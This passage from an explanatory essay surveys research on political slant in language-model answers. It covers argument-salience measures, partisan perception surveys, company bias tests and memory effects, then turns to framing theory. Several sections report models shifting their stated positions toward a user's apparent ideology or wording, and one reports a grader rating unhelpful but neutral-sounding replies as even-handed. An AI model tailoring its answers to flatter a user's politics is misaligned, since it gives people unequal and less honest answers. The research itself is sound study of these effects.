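The factor of 46 rests on estimated changes in people's intentions to get vaccinated, and the researchers did not observe who actually did. Unflagged posts are also not necessarily accurate, since fact-checkers never look at most posts. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, a platform could have removed every flagged falsehood and left most of the effect in place.

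In each of these cases, the reader can form a false belief about a fact: that a fight ended the relationship, that the fund is safe, that the vaccine is likely to kill. Someone can state that belief and show that it is wrong, though this takes work. But a person who has read only the duties answer may believe nothing false and may just care a little less about human rights than if they had read the protection answer. The history summaries that Shu and colleagues tested were also accurate, yet they shifted opinions.

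### Facts that values depend on

Error and slant are not entirely separate, because value judgements usually rest partly on facts that can be checked. The duties answer relies on the claim that many states sign human rights treaties without changing their conduct. If research showed that the treaties reliably reduce torture, an answer that left readers thinking they are ineffective would be wrong on an important point.

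How much such a finding would settle depends on why a person values rights. Someone who supports the treaties because they protect people should care a lot about whether they work. Someone who thinks rights follow from human dignity would consider rights important even if no treaty ever restrained a government. Someone who firmly believes in national sovereignty might object to the treaties more strongly after learning that they work. Checking the facts can therefore narrow a dispute about values, sometimes by a lot, without ending it.

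Slant and error can also appear in the same answer, and models pushed to be as persuasive as possible tend to become less accurate. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) includes a museum label that a model wrote when asked about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. The label described a dam bursting and sweeping away villages. The actual accident was an explosion in a tank of nuclear waste near Kyshtym, which spread radiation across the Urals and which the authorities concealed. Anyone who looked up the dam would discover the mistake and learn that the label had left out the radiation. If the model had written only that "an industrial accident forced the evacuation of several villages", the label would still have omitted the radiation and the cover-up, but a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct.

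Ortu and colleagues developed a way to score omissions of that sort. They collected 500 contested events and wrote two short accounts of each, one based on mainstream scholarship and one on a distorted version that a government or movement has promoted. They used three language models to assess whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account and, if it was not, to grade how far it departed from that account. One grade was for leaving out or softening the central facts, and another was for treating both accounts as equally valid. When requests were worded neutrally, the share of answers that were not closer to the scholarly account ranged from 11% (Grok 3 mini) to 32% (Mistral 7B).

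Even with written references, the judges often disagreed. On the same set of answers, one judge put GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate at 8% and another at 28%. The researchers compiled the references without professional historians and do not treat them as definitive.

A similar test for the importance of human rights could use the protection answer and the duties answer as references and measure which one a model's replies resemble more. This would show whether the model leans toward one answer, and which one. But in the history test, scholarship supports one account over the other, so the researchers can count a move away from it as a failure. Neither answer about human rights has that kind of support, so a high score for resembling one of them would not by itself show that the model had failed.

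## How slanted current models are, and what changes their slant

Researchers can measure which side an answer favours without deciding whether it should. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan published the most detailed method so far in November 2026. They compare each answer with a fixed list of the main arguments on a question, then record which arguments it includes, how many words each one gets and which comes first. They call this distribution of emphasis "argument salience".

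### Counting arguments and words

The list comes from a public collection of debate topics. Crowd workers wrote short arguments on 28 topics, including capital punishment, assisted suicide, homeschooling and school uniforms. A professional debater then wrote 243 "key points" that sum up the main considerations, 127 for the proposals and 116 against. For example, one key point for abolishing capital punishment is that the penalty is irreversible, and one against is that the penalty prevents crimes.

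Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan turned each topic into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" They asked eight models each question five times at each of six length settings: limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no limit. That should have produced 6,720 answers, but two models refused some questions about prostitution or sex selection, which left 6,645. For each answer, an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified every key point as asserted, mentioned only to be rejected, or left out.

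The presence of an argument *a* is the share of runs in which the model asserts it, where N is the number of runs:

APM(a) = (number of runs that assert a) / N

If four of a model's five 100-word answers include the argument that executions are irreversible, that argument has a presence of 0.8 at that length. Coverage is the average presence of all the key points.

A 50-word answer has room for only a few arguments, so the ones a model keeps are presumably those it treats as essential. A key point counts as "core" if the model asserts it in at least three of five answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words. It is "contextual" if it reaches that threshold at only some of these limits, "marginal" if it appears but never reaches the threshold, and "absent" if it never appears. A model's priority score weights these four groups 3, 2, 1 and 0. Between 13% and 22% of the key points were core, depending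 on the model. However, a model that varies its arguments from run to run will have few core points even if it has no preference among them, so the share of core points is a poor measure of how selective a model is.

The next measure is the number of words an answer devotes to an argument:

S(a) = dist(a) + Σ len(s) / owns(s)

Here dist(a) is the number of words that express only argument *a*. Each *s* is a stretch of words that expresses several arguments, len(s) is its length in words, and owns(s) is the number of arguments that share it. In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", the words "reduce bullying" express one argument, "improve focus" expresses another, and both share "uniforms". Each argument therefore gets 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 words. The count ignores connectives such as "and", as well as hedges such as "some argue".

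Dividing by the length of the whole answer, W, gives the argument's share:

λ(a) = S(a) / W

In a 50-word answer, 2.5 words would be a share of 0.05.

The two sample answers about human rights show what λ can and cannot detect. In the protection answer, 22 of the 82 words belong to the argument that rights protect people from abusive governments, so λ = 22 / 82 ≈ 0.27. The table covers this argument and one objection in both answers. Its hand counts exclude attributions such as "some regimes claim that" but, unlike the full method, include small words such as "a". The closing sentences do not count towards any argument because they pass a judgement.

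| Argument | Protection answer | Duties answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rights protect people from abusive governments | 0.27, asserted | 0.06, rejected |
| Human rights are a Western idea | 0.12, rejected | 0.13, asserted |

The first argument gets more than four times as much space in the protection answer as in the other. The objection gets almost the same share of both answers, so a word count alone would not show that one answer rejects it and the other endorses it.

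### The direction of the lean

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the arguments on two scales to see whether the emphasis follows a political pattern. The social scale runs from libertarian (favouring personal freedom) to authoritarian (favouring authority and order), and the economic scale runs from left to right. Two AI models labelled the topics independently, and the researchers kept only the labels both models agreed on, then checked those by hand. Nineteen topics relate to the social scale and nine to the economic scale, with two topics counted in both.

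A positive "tilt" means a model gives more emphasis to libertarian or left arguments. The list contains slightly more libertarian and left arguments than opposing ones, so a model that treated every argument alike would still score 0.040 on the social scale and 0.063 on the economic one. The table shows how far each model exceeds that baseline, first for priority (which arguments it keeps when its answer must be short) and then for elaboration (how many words it gives them).

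| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.202 | +0.055 | +0.113 | +0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.322 | +0.116 | +0.175 | +0.314 |
| GPT-4o | +0.305 | +0.157 | +0.276 | +0.373 |
| Grok 4 | +0.261 | +0.026 | +0.185 | +0.098 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.230 | +0.159 | +0.141 | +0.280 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.251 | +0.174 | +0.254 | +0.278 |
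| Kimi K3 | +0.272 | +0.146 | +0.161 | +0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.274 | +0.099 | +0.198 | +0.202 |

Every model favours libertarian and left arguments on both measures. Coverage gives the same result, with the marginal exception of Grok 4, which included slightly more left than right arguments but fell 0.048 below the economic baseline. Its economic lean is also weak on the other two measures, and varies enough between runs that it could be close to zero.

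The first argument in an answer leans the same way. On average, 62.5% of answers on social topics opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of those on economic topics opened with a left-wing one. Models sometimes opened with an argument to reject it, and they did this more often with authoritarian and right-wing arguments. They rejected 9.6% of authoritarian openings and 2.0% of libertarian ones on social topics, and 5.4% of right-wing openings and 2.4% of left-wing ones on economic topics.

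These figures show a consistent lean, but the answers are hardly propaganda, since more than a third of those on social topics opened with the authoritarian side. Models also differ in how openly they take a position. Conclusions and recommendations made up 23.0% of Qwen3.7-Plus's words and 10.2% of Grok 4's.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan advise against reading the tilt scores as absolute amounts of bias, because the scores depend on the list of arguments and on how each measure weights them. The economic results are based on only nine topics. A single AI judge made all the measurements, although it agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers did not test whether the emphasis affects readers, and they do not claim that the favoured arguments are wrong. If the case against the death penalty is stronger, a careful and honest answer might give it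 more space.

### What readers see and what companies test

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking 10,007 Americans to compare pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, which produced 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

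Agreement between the parties matters because partisans might see any balanced answer as hostile to their side. If the survey had captured only that reaction, Democrats would have reported a conservative slant. But perceived slant depends partly on the audience, and readers in another country could place the same answers elsewhere on the political spectrum.

The survey and the word counts show the same direction of lean but differ on which models lean most. Participants saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. In the table above, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest social tilt for priority, while GPT-4o has the largest tilts for elaboration. Differences in model versions and topics may explain part of the mismatch. Readers may also notice an opinionated sentence more easily than a missing argument.

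OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests the company's own models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better, though OpenAI's own reference answers scored above 0. The older models scored up to 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

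OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. This figure is little evidence of how biased political answers are, because the total includes responses to non-political requests, such as those for recipes or code. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no newer scores.

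Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a different test, in which a model receives two requests on one topic from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A grader checks whether both replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%.

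Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a tested model and the grader, so its grades may be biased. Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

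Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on this test, yet it leaned libertarian and left on all three of Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's main measures. These results are compatible because Anthropic tested whether the model serves both sides equally well when the user names a side. A model can do that and still lean in its default answers, when the user hasn't named a side, such as when someone asks how important human rights are. Anthropic also ran its test with the standing instructions that Claude receives on its own website, which include directions on political neutrality.

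Another benchmark, *VAL-Bench*, rewards almost the opposite behaviour. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) took about 115,000 disputes from Wikipedia and asked models to explain why they believed one side, then why they believed the other. A judge rated each pair of answers from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement), and the researchers converted the average to a scale from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 66 and OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model scored 19, so GPT-5's two answers usually contradicted each other. Claude scored higher partly because it declined to take a side, which the scale counts as consistent. A model that argued well for both sides would do well on Anthropic's test and badly on this one, so whether a model counts as "unbiased" depends on the test used.

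### Training data and human ratings

Developers train a language model to predict large amounts of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further to behave as an assistant, often using ratings of its answers from people or other models. Either stage could introduce a slant. The text may contain more arguments, or better-written ones, for one side, and raters may prefer answers that match their own views.

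Similar errors in rival companies' models suggest that the errors come from the training text. Javed and colleagues found that models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to hedge about the rights of the same national and ethnic groups. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.70 to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers suggest that the models learned from common sources in which writers discuss groups involved in conflicts more equivocally. But the companies could also have trained their assistants in similar ways, and the correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

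The later stage of training, which turns a model into an assistant, changes how models handle disputes. Gupta and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air before and after this stage and found that its consistency score rose from 7 to 34 out of 100. The score measures how firmly a model holds a position, whatever that position is. Before-and-after comparisons of other models have generally found that this stage increases a liberal lean.

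Developers can also train against a slant. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude for answers that fit a written list of traits, including answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Claude Sonnet 4.5 still leans, which suggests that such training does not remove the slant completely. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the training has reduced the slant, because they have no version trained without those traits for comparison.

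The evidence conflicts on whether models that companies keep private differ in slant from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found markedly more progressive cultural views in the private models. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results, both groups exceed the social baseline for priority by almost the same amount on average, 0.27 for the four private models and 0.26 for the four open-weight ones. A model's slant when it answers a questionnaire about its views may differ from its slant when it chooses arguments for an essay.

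### Instructions the user does not see

A company that offers a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Polarization Research Lab reports that in the survey of Americans, a short instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the left-leaning slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans, and users reported more satisfaction with the answers.

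An instruction can also create a slant. When Samway and colleagues told models to act as defenders of either individual rights or government authority, the answers under the two instructions differed by an average of 3.1 points in English on the scale from 1 to 5. Gemma 3 27B normally rejected most restrictions, with an average of 2.27, but approached 5 when told to defend the government. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction, though it was easier to steer in other languages than in English.

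These instructions are blunt, and a business would rarely tell its customer-service assistant to put social control above all else. But the results show that a model's usual position does not predict how much instructions will change it. Gemma had the second-lowest score of all the models without instructions and changed the most with them. Businesses that build on Claude also do not have to follow the neutrality rules on Anthropic's own website, and can set different values within Anthropic's usage policy.

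### The wording of the question

Users can slant a model's answer without meaning to, because many common phrases are associated with one side of a dispute. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues use "ideological mimicry" to mean a model's tendency to move towards the position that a user's words or background suggest. They tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, collected both multiple-choice and free-text answers, and scored every answer on a five-point scale.

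Swapping one side's terms for the other's, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", moved the models' positions by 0.74 points on average, in the direction the wording suggested. The effect was largest for questions about Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01) and smallest for immigration (0.28).

Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three private ones. Among the private models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs when answering multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Free-text answers, which are closer to what people read, switched less often, 9.8% of the time for the open-weight models and 1.2% for the private ones. The open-weight rate for free-text answers is uncertain because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5%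 depending on which AI judge did the scoring.

Assumptions built into the question had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. For example, one question might assume that immigration puts pressure on public services, and another that it contributes to economic growth. This result is harder to interpret because a sensible answer would address the consideration raised in the question. But it is a problem if an answer to a question about strained hospitals supports tighter limits on immigration without mentioning other considerations.

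Compared with neutral questions from national election surveys, wording from the "pro" side shifted models' answers by 0.74 points, while wording from the "anti" side shifted them by only 0.23. Models also moved towards the "pro" side when users described themselves as liberal. OpenAI found a similar imbalance in its own models, where emotionally charged liberal questions made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did.

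Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short biographies of invented users without changing the question. Telling a model that the user was liberal or conservative made a large difference. The gap between liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points among the open-weight models, and was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often gave no usable answer to questions with a biography, and failed more often when the user was conservative, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

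The experiment does not identify the cause. The models may have learned from ordinary text that certain terms go with certain opinions, or from human ratings that people like agreement. Either way, a single score for a model's politics is incomplete, because two people with opposing views can get different answers to essentially the same question.

### What the chatbot remembers

Few people state their politics when they ask a question, but a chatbot may be able to infer them from earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory uses those conversations to tailor later replies, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. Most tests don't capture this because they start with no conversation history.

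*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, tested real users' accounts. From October 31 to November 3, just before the US midterm elections, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension put the same political questions to each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers were personalised.

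The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. The researchers measured how much two answers without memory differed from each other, then how much answers with memory differed from those without it. The second difference was larger by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. These standard deviations are based on the spread of the answers, not of people's opinions, so the figures don't measure how far any user's views moved.

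The slant was in what the replies emphasized, so a user looking for open endorsements or partisan sources would have found almost nothing to object to. Only 2 of 576 replies to requests for voting advice recommended outright whom to vote for, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources.

AI models used to judge partisan slant are themselves biased. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of "far left" content but only 2.0% of "far right" content. This bias matters less in the Princeton study because it compares answers with memory on and off. A judge that rates everything too far to the left does so in both conditions, so the error largely cancels out. It would matter much more if the researchers had tried to measure ChatGPT's overall slant.

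The shift in real accounts was far smaller than the one Macmillan-Scott and colleagues produced with biographies. They told the model the user's ideology outright and had it choose from five options. In the real accounts, ChatGPT had to infer ideology from old conversations and wrote full answers. Many of the election questions were also about matters of record, such as where candidates stand, which leave less room for adaptation than questions of value. The Princeton figures are preliminary and cover one chatbot during four days of one election.

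### Human rights

Models' support for human rights depends partly on whose rights they are, which rights they are, and what language the user writes in.

Every model Javed and colleagues tested hedged less and gave clear affirmation more often than average for six groups: Ukrainians, Turkish people, Japanese people, Jamaicans, Indians and Ghanaians. The largest disparities involved groups associated with armed conflicts, but the models also hedged a lot for Americans and Chinese people.

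To check whether the models were hedging about vague rights rather than particular groups, the researchers ranked the questions by how much hedging they drew for the six favoured groups. The other groups fared worse on nearly every question, including those where the favoured groups always got a plain yes. The gap was much wider for the rights to a nationality and to return to one's country, which are politically disputed for stateless peoples, but also for the right to own property.

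Rewording the questions changed the overall amount of hedging but hardly affected which groups received it. This held when the researchers asked whether a group should be *denied* a right, and when they added "given their history". The comparison between models is weaker because Gemini 1.5 Pro, which hedged least, also graded the answers. Newer models may do better than those tested in late 2024.

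Models' answers also vary with the right in question. The models that Samway and colleagues tested accepted limits most readily on property, freedom of movement and education, and least readily on freedom from torture, the presumption of innocence and recognition as a person before the law. This pattern only partly fits the political lean in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's results. A libertarian lean would explain the strong defence of people accused by the state, and a left-wing lean might explain the readiness to limit property rights, but neither explains why the models accepted limits on education so readily.

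The models' answers changed with the circumstances in ways many people would find reasonable. Models accepted severe restrictions more readily in an emergency than in normal times, and more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. They also accepted mild restrictions more readily than severe ones. International law allows governments more latitude in emergencies, so some of this variation may reflect the law rather than a slant.

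The effect of language is much harder to defend. Most models endorsed restrictions more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish, although the situations were the same. The most extreme case was the old model GPT-3.5, which averaged 2.82 (mild rejection) in Spanish and 4.6 (near-total endorsement) in Hindi. In Zulu, scores ranged from 1.74 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

Translation may account for part of the difference. Software translated the situations from English, then translated the replies back before an AI judge scored them, and translation can soften a firm "no". The researchers found that the meaning mostly survived, but they urge particular caution about Zulu. People also found the replies difficult to score. Two human annotators gave the same score to 56% of a sample of replies, and their scores were within one point of each other for 95%.

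Translation alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-3.5's. If newer models still behave this way, a student in Delhi who asks in Hindi whether the government may restrict a right could get a more permissive answer than a classmate who asks in English, and neither would have reason to suspect the difference.

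## How a frame changes a reader's judgement

A slanted answer can shift a reader's attitude without changing their factual beliefs. Political psychologists usually explain this with a model in which people weigh several considerations against one another, and a text can change how much weight each one gets.

### Values and weights

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman apply this model to framing in *Framing Theory* (2007), an influential review. They took it from psychology, where Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had developed it as the expectancy-value model. A person's attitude is a weighted sum:

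attitude = Σ vᵢwᵢ

Each *i* is a consideration, vᵢ is how good or bad it makes the thing look to the person, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that consideration. In the examples here, the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a reader has two thoughts about human rights. Rights protect people from abusive governments, which the reader scores at +3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Rights also let outsiders interfere in a country's affairs, which the reader scores at −2. If both thoughts weigh the same, the reader is mildly favourable:

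(3 × 0.5) + (−2 × 0.5) = 0.5

The reader then sees the protection answer, which dwells on torture victims and jailed dissidents, and abuse by governments now seems the more important matter. The weights move to 0.7 and 0.3:

(3 × 0.7) + (−2 × 0.3) = 1.5

The reader thinks exactly as well of protection as before, and exactly as badly of interference, but supports human rights more.

Learning a new fact can change a score rather than the weights. If the same reader read convincing research that human rights treaties greatly reduce torture, the score for protection might rise from +3 to +5 while the weights stayed equal. A text can also introduce a consideration the reader had never thought of, such as anti-colonial movements' use of human rights. The table compares these routes, using invented numbers.

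| What the text changes | Values | Weights | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Emphasis | +3, −2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.5 |
| A belief about a familiar consideration | +5, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Adds a new consideration | +3, −2, +4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.2 |

A survey measuring only how important readers think human rights are would record the same score of 1.5 for the reader who saw a new emphasis and the reader who learned about treaties. But a fact-checker could check only the information about treaties.

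The model also predicts that emphasis has the most effect on people with mixed feelings. With two considerations, the change in attitude equals the shift in weight multiplied by the gap between the two values, which here is 0.2 × 5 = 1. For a committed supporter who scores the considerations at +4 and +3, the gap is 1, so the same shift in weight would change their attitude by only 0.2.

The model helps researchers distinguish changes in emphasis, beliefs and the list of considerations when they interpret an experiment. Readers don't do this arithmetic as they read, however, and a long chatbot answer can change all three at once.

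### What has to happen in the reader's mind

A consideration can influence a reader's judgement only if the reader has it in memory, thinks of it when making the judgement and finds it relevant. Chong and Druckman call these conditions availability, accessibility and applicability.

A consideration is available to a reader only if they understand it. An appeal to "national sovereignty" won't affect someone to whom the phrase means little unless the text explains it, in which case the reader learns something new as well as seeing a different emphasis. Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, found that frames gave new considerations to people who were moderately aware of politics or had weak political values, and also changed how important they thought existing ones were. Among highly aware people and those with strong values, frames changed only the importance.

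A reader may understand a consideration and still not think of it when forming an opinion. Mentioning it early, often or vividly makes it come to mind more easily, but only if the reader pays attention. Laenen describes a Finnish experiment that sent people a letter about a pension reform two weeks before a survey. The letter had a negligible effect on those who did not remember receiving it. In another experiment, researchers sent citizens a receipt showing how the government spent their taxes. Only 25% recalled getting it, and it made no discernible difference to their policy preferences. Survey experiments, by contrast, show the text to people who have agreed to take part, and often exclude those who fail an attention check. Laenen warns that they may therefore overestimate how much framing matters outside a survey.

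Applicability fails when the reader thinks of the consideration but dismisses it. Someone may agree that sovereignty matters but think it has no bearing on whether a government may torture prisoners. According to Chong and Druckman, people judge whether a consideration applies mainly when they are motivated to think the issue through, or when they hear competing frames that prompt a comparison. Otherwise, they may rely on whatever comes to mind.

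Nelson, Clawson and Oxley's experiment with news about a Ku Klux Klan rally helps to show which condition matters. *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997) reports that people who saw the rally framed as a free-speech issue were more tolerant of the Klan than people who saw it framed as a public-order issue. If frames worked just by bringing an idea to mind, free speech should have been relatively more accessible after the first story and public order after the second. The researchers found no such difference. The stories did change how important people considered public order, which corresponds to the weight w in the model. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, gave the same results.

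A single clause can greatly change how people answer a contested question. Chong and Druckman cite a survey by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, who asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. When the question began "Given the importance of free speech", 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence". Most adults already know that free speech matters and that rallies can turn violent, so they can hardly have learned much from either clause, though the second may have led them to think that this particular rally was likely to be dangerous, which would be new information.

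### Changing the value instead of the weight

Equivalence framing, as in the disease problem, gives people no new considerations to weigh. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 152 students the "lives saved" version and 155 others the "deaths" version. In the first group, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life gained or lost feels like less than the one before. The starting point depends on the wording. "Saved" measures from a situation in which everyone dies, while "will die" measures from one in which everyone lives. To see why this reverses the choice, suppose that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, a curve chosen here only for illustration:

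| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 ≈ 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2 |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20 | ⅔ × −√600 ≈ −16.3 |

The certain option has the higher value with the first wording, while the gamble looks less bad with the second. In the expectancy-value model, the wording changes v, the value of each outcome, whereas the Klan story changed w.

In a less famous problem from the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. The 73% who made both choices ended up with a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they rejected combine to give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed another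 86 people the combined options, everyone chose the better pair.

A person who sees both versions of the disease problem can work out that they describe the same outcomes and should get the same answer. A reader can't correct for the frame in the same way with the two sample answers about human rights, because the protection answer and the duties answer present different facts. Comparing them gives the reader more to think about but doesn't reveal an inconsistency.

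Rewording statistics about real political problems affects people's judgements much less consistently. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman note that political scientists have rarely tested equivalence framing on actual problems and their possible solutions. Laenen describes an experiment in which researchers told some people that about 20% of the population had inadequate access to health care, and others that about 80% had adequate access. Neither version detectably changed how high a priority people thought the government should give the problem. In another experiment, people preferred higher unemployment benefits when researchers stated the current amounts per month rather than per week, but a similar test found contrasting results.

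### How large the effects are on average

Textbooks tend to retell experiments that worked, so the average over many studies is a better guide. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. A medium effect is usually taken to be about half a standard deviation, several times the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for uninstructed GPT-4o summaries. Effects on behaviour were negligible, and effects were small in the more realistic studies where people saw competing frames.

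In Laenen's review of framing studies on social policy, such as pensions and unemployment benefits, about 30% of the studies found that every frame they tested had a statistically significant effect, 9% found no effect, and about 60% had mixed results. In one mixed study, describing the health of potential recipients changed support for disability benefits, but describing their race did not.

These percentages show how often researchers detected an effect, not how large it was. One frame that emphasised the need for pension reform lowered opposition to a later retirement age from 38.3% to 33.4%. At the other extreme, 70% of participants in one study changed their opinion of a universal basic income after learning how it would affect their own household's income and poverty. Laenen counts this study as framing, but it gave participants highly relevant new information, which is closer to changing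 their beliefs than to changing the emphasis. The review covers only peer-reviewed articles and academic book chapters, so it may miss unpublished experiments that found no effect.

Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, found that framing climate change as a threat to national security, human rights or the environment had no overall effect on how important people considered climate policy. In March 2015, they randomly divided 1,053 American adults into seven groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a paragraph using one of the three frames, either with or without its official source. Everyone then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10 and ranked it against five other global issues, including terrorism and nuclear weapons.

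Average effects can hide opposite shifts among different groups of readers. Some of the frames made climate policy seem less important to Republicans and people on the political right, and sometimes more important to Democrats and people on the left. These patterns tended to be strongest when the paragraph named its source, such as the Department of Defense or the United Nations refugee agency.

The null result does not rule out a small effect. Each group had only about 150 people, so a rough calculation suggests that the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between one frame and no text, but would probably have missed a difference half that size. Americans had also been hearing about climate change for decades. The human rights paragraph never used the words "human rights". It described displaced people, poverty and scarce water, which many readers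 had presumably heard about before.

### What weakens a frame

Readers are harder to sway when they also meet the other side's frame. In Sniderman and Theriault's research, people who heard two opposing frames tended to choose the position that fitted their own values. A simple explanation from the expectancy-value model is that the frames push the weights in opposite directions, so the reader ends up near the starting point. Comparing the frames may also encourage people to ask which consideration is relevant. There is therefore reason to doubt that a token mention of the other side helps much. A reader of the protection answer, for example, never meets a competing frame of comparable strength.

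Strong prior attitudes also limit framing effects. In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by moving further towards the position they already associated with their party, whichever side the frame favoured. In laboratory studies of obscure topics, by contrast, participants may be forming an opinion for the first time.

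A frame's effect can depend on the reader's values. Mobayed and Sanders (2022), in *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, showed 1,076 British people arguments about refugees that appealed to care, fairness, loyalty or sanctity. The choice of frame made no significant difference on average, but appeals to care, for example, worked better on people who rated care highly. The frames did not reliably change whether participants donated 20p of their £1 payment to a refugee charity or signed a petition, which fits Amsalem and Zoizner's finding about behaviour. The researchers acknowledge a serious flaw in the experiment, which is that the comparison group read about lobbyists and voting systems instead of a neutral text about refugees. The differences between the moral frames are therefore more informative than any comparison with that group.

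In most of the studies that Laenen reviews, people who knew more about politics or the policy were less susceptible to framing. There are exceptions, including an experiment in which politically interested people were easier to talk out of their initial view of a basic income. Interest may give people more counterarguments, but it may also make them pay closer attention to the argument they hear. It is fairly rare for a frame to backfire and push people away from the position it was meant to promote.

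A frame also persuades readers less when they distrust its source, although the evidence is thin. Laenen found only five studies of social policy that varied who delivered the message. In one, information about policies' cost-effectiveness influenced Americans when it came from their own political side but not when it came from the other. Its effect was even stronger when it came from a non-partisan research organisation. In Denmark, politically aware supporters of the right-wing Liberal Party became more favourable to privatising home care after the Social Democrats stressed its disadvantages. *Who Said What?* (Hartman and Weber, 2009) likewise concluded that a match between the source's identity and the reader's matters, although its results were mixed when people met competing frames. A chatbot that readers regard as impartial might have some of the research organisation's advantage, but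 these experiments did not test that.

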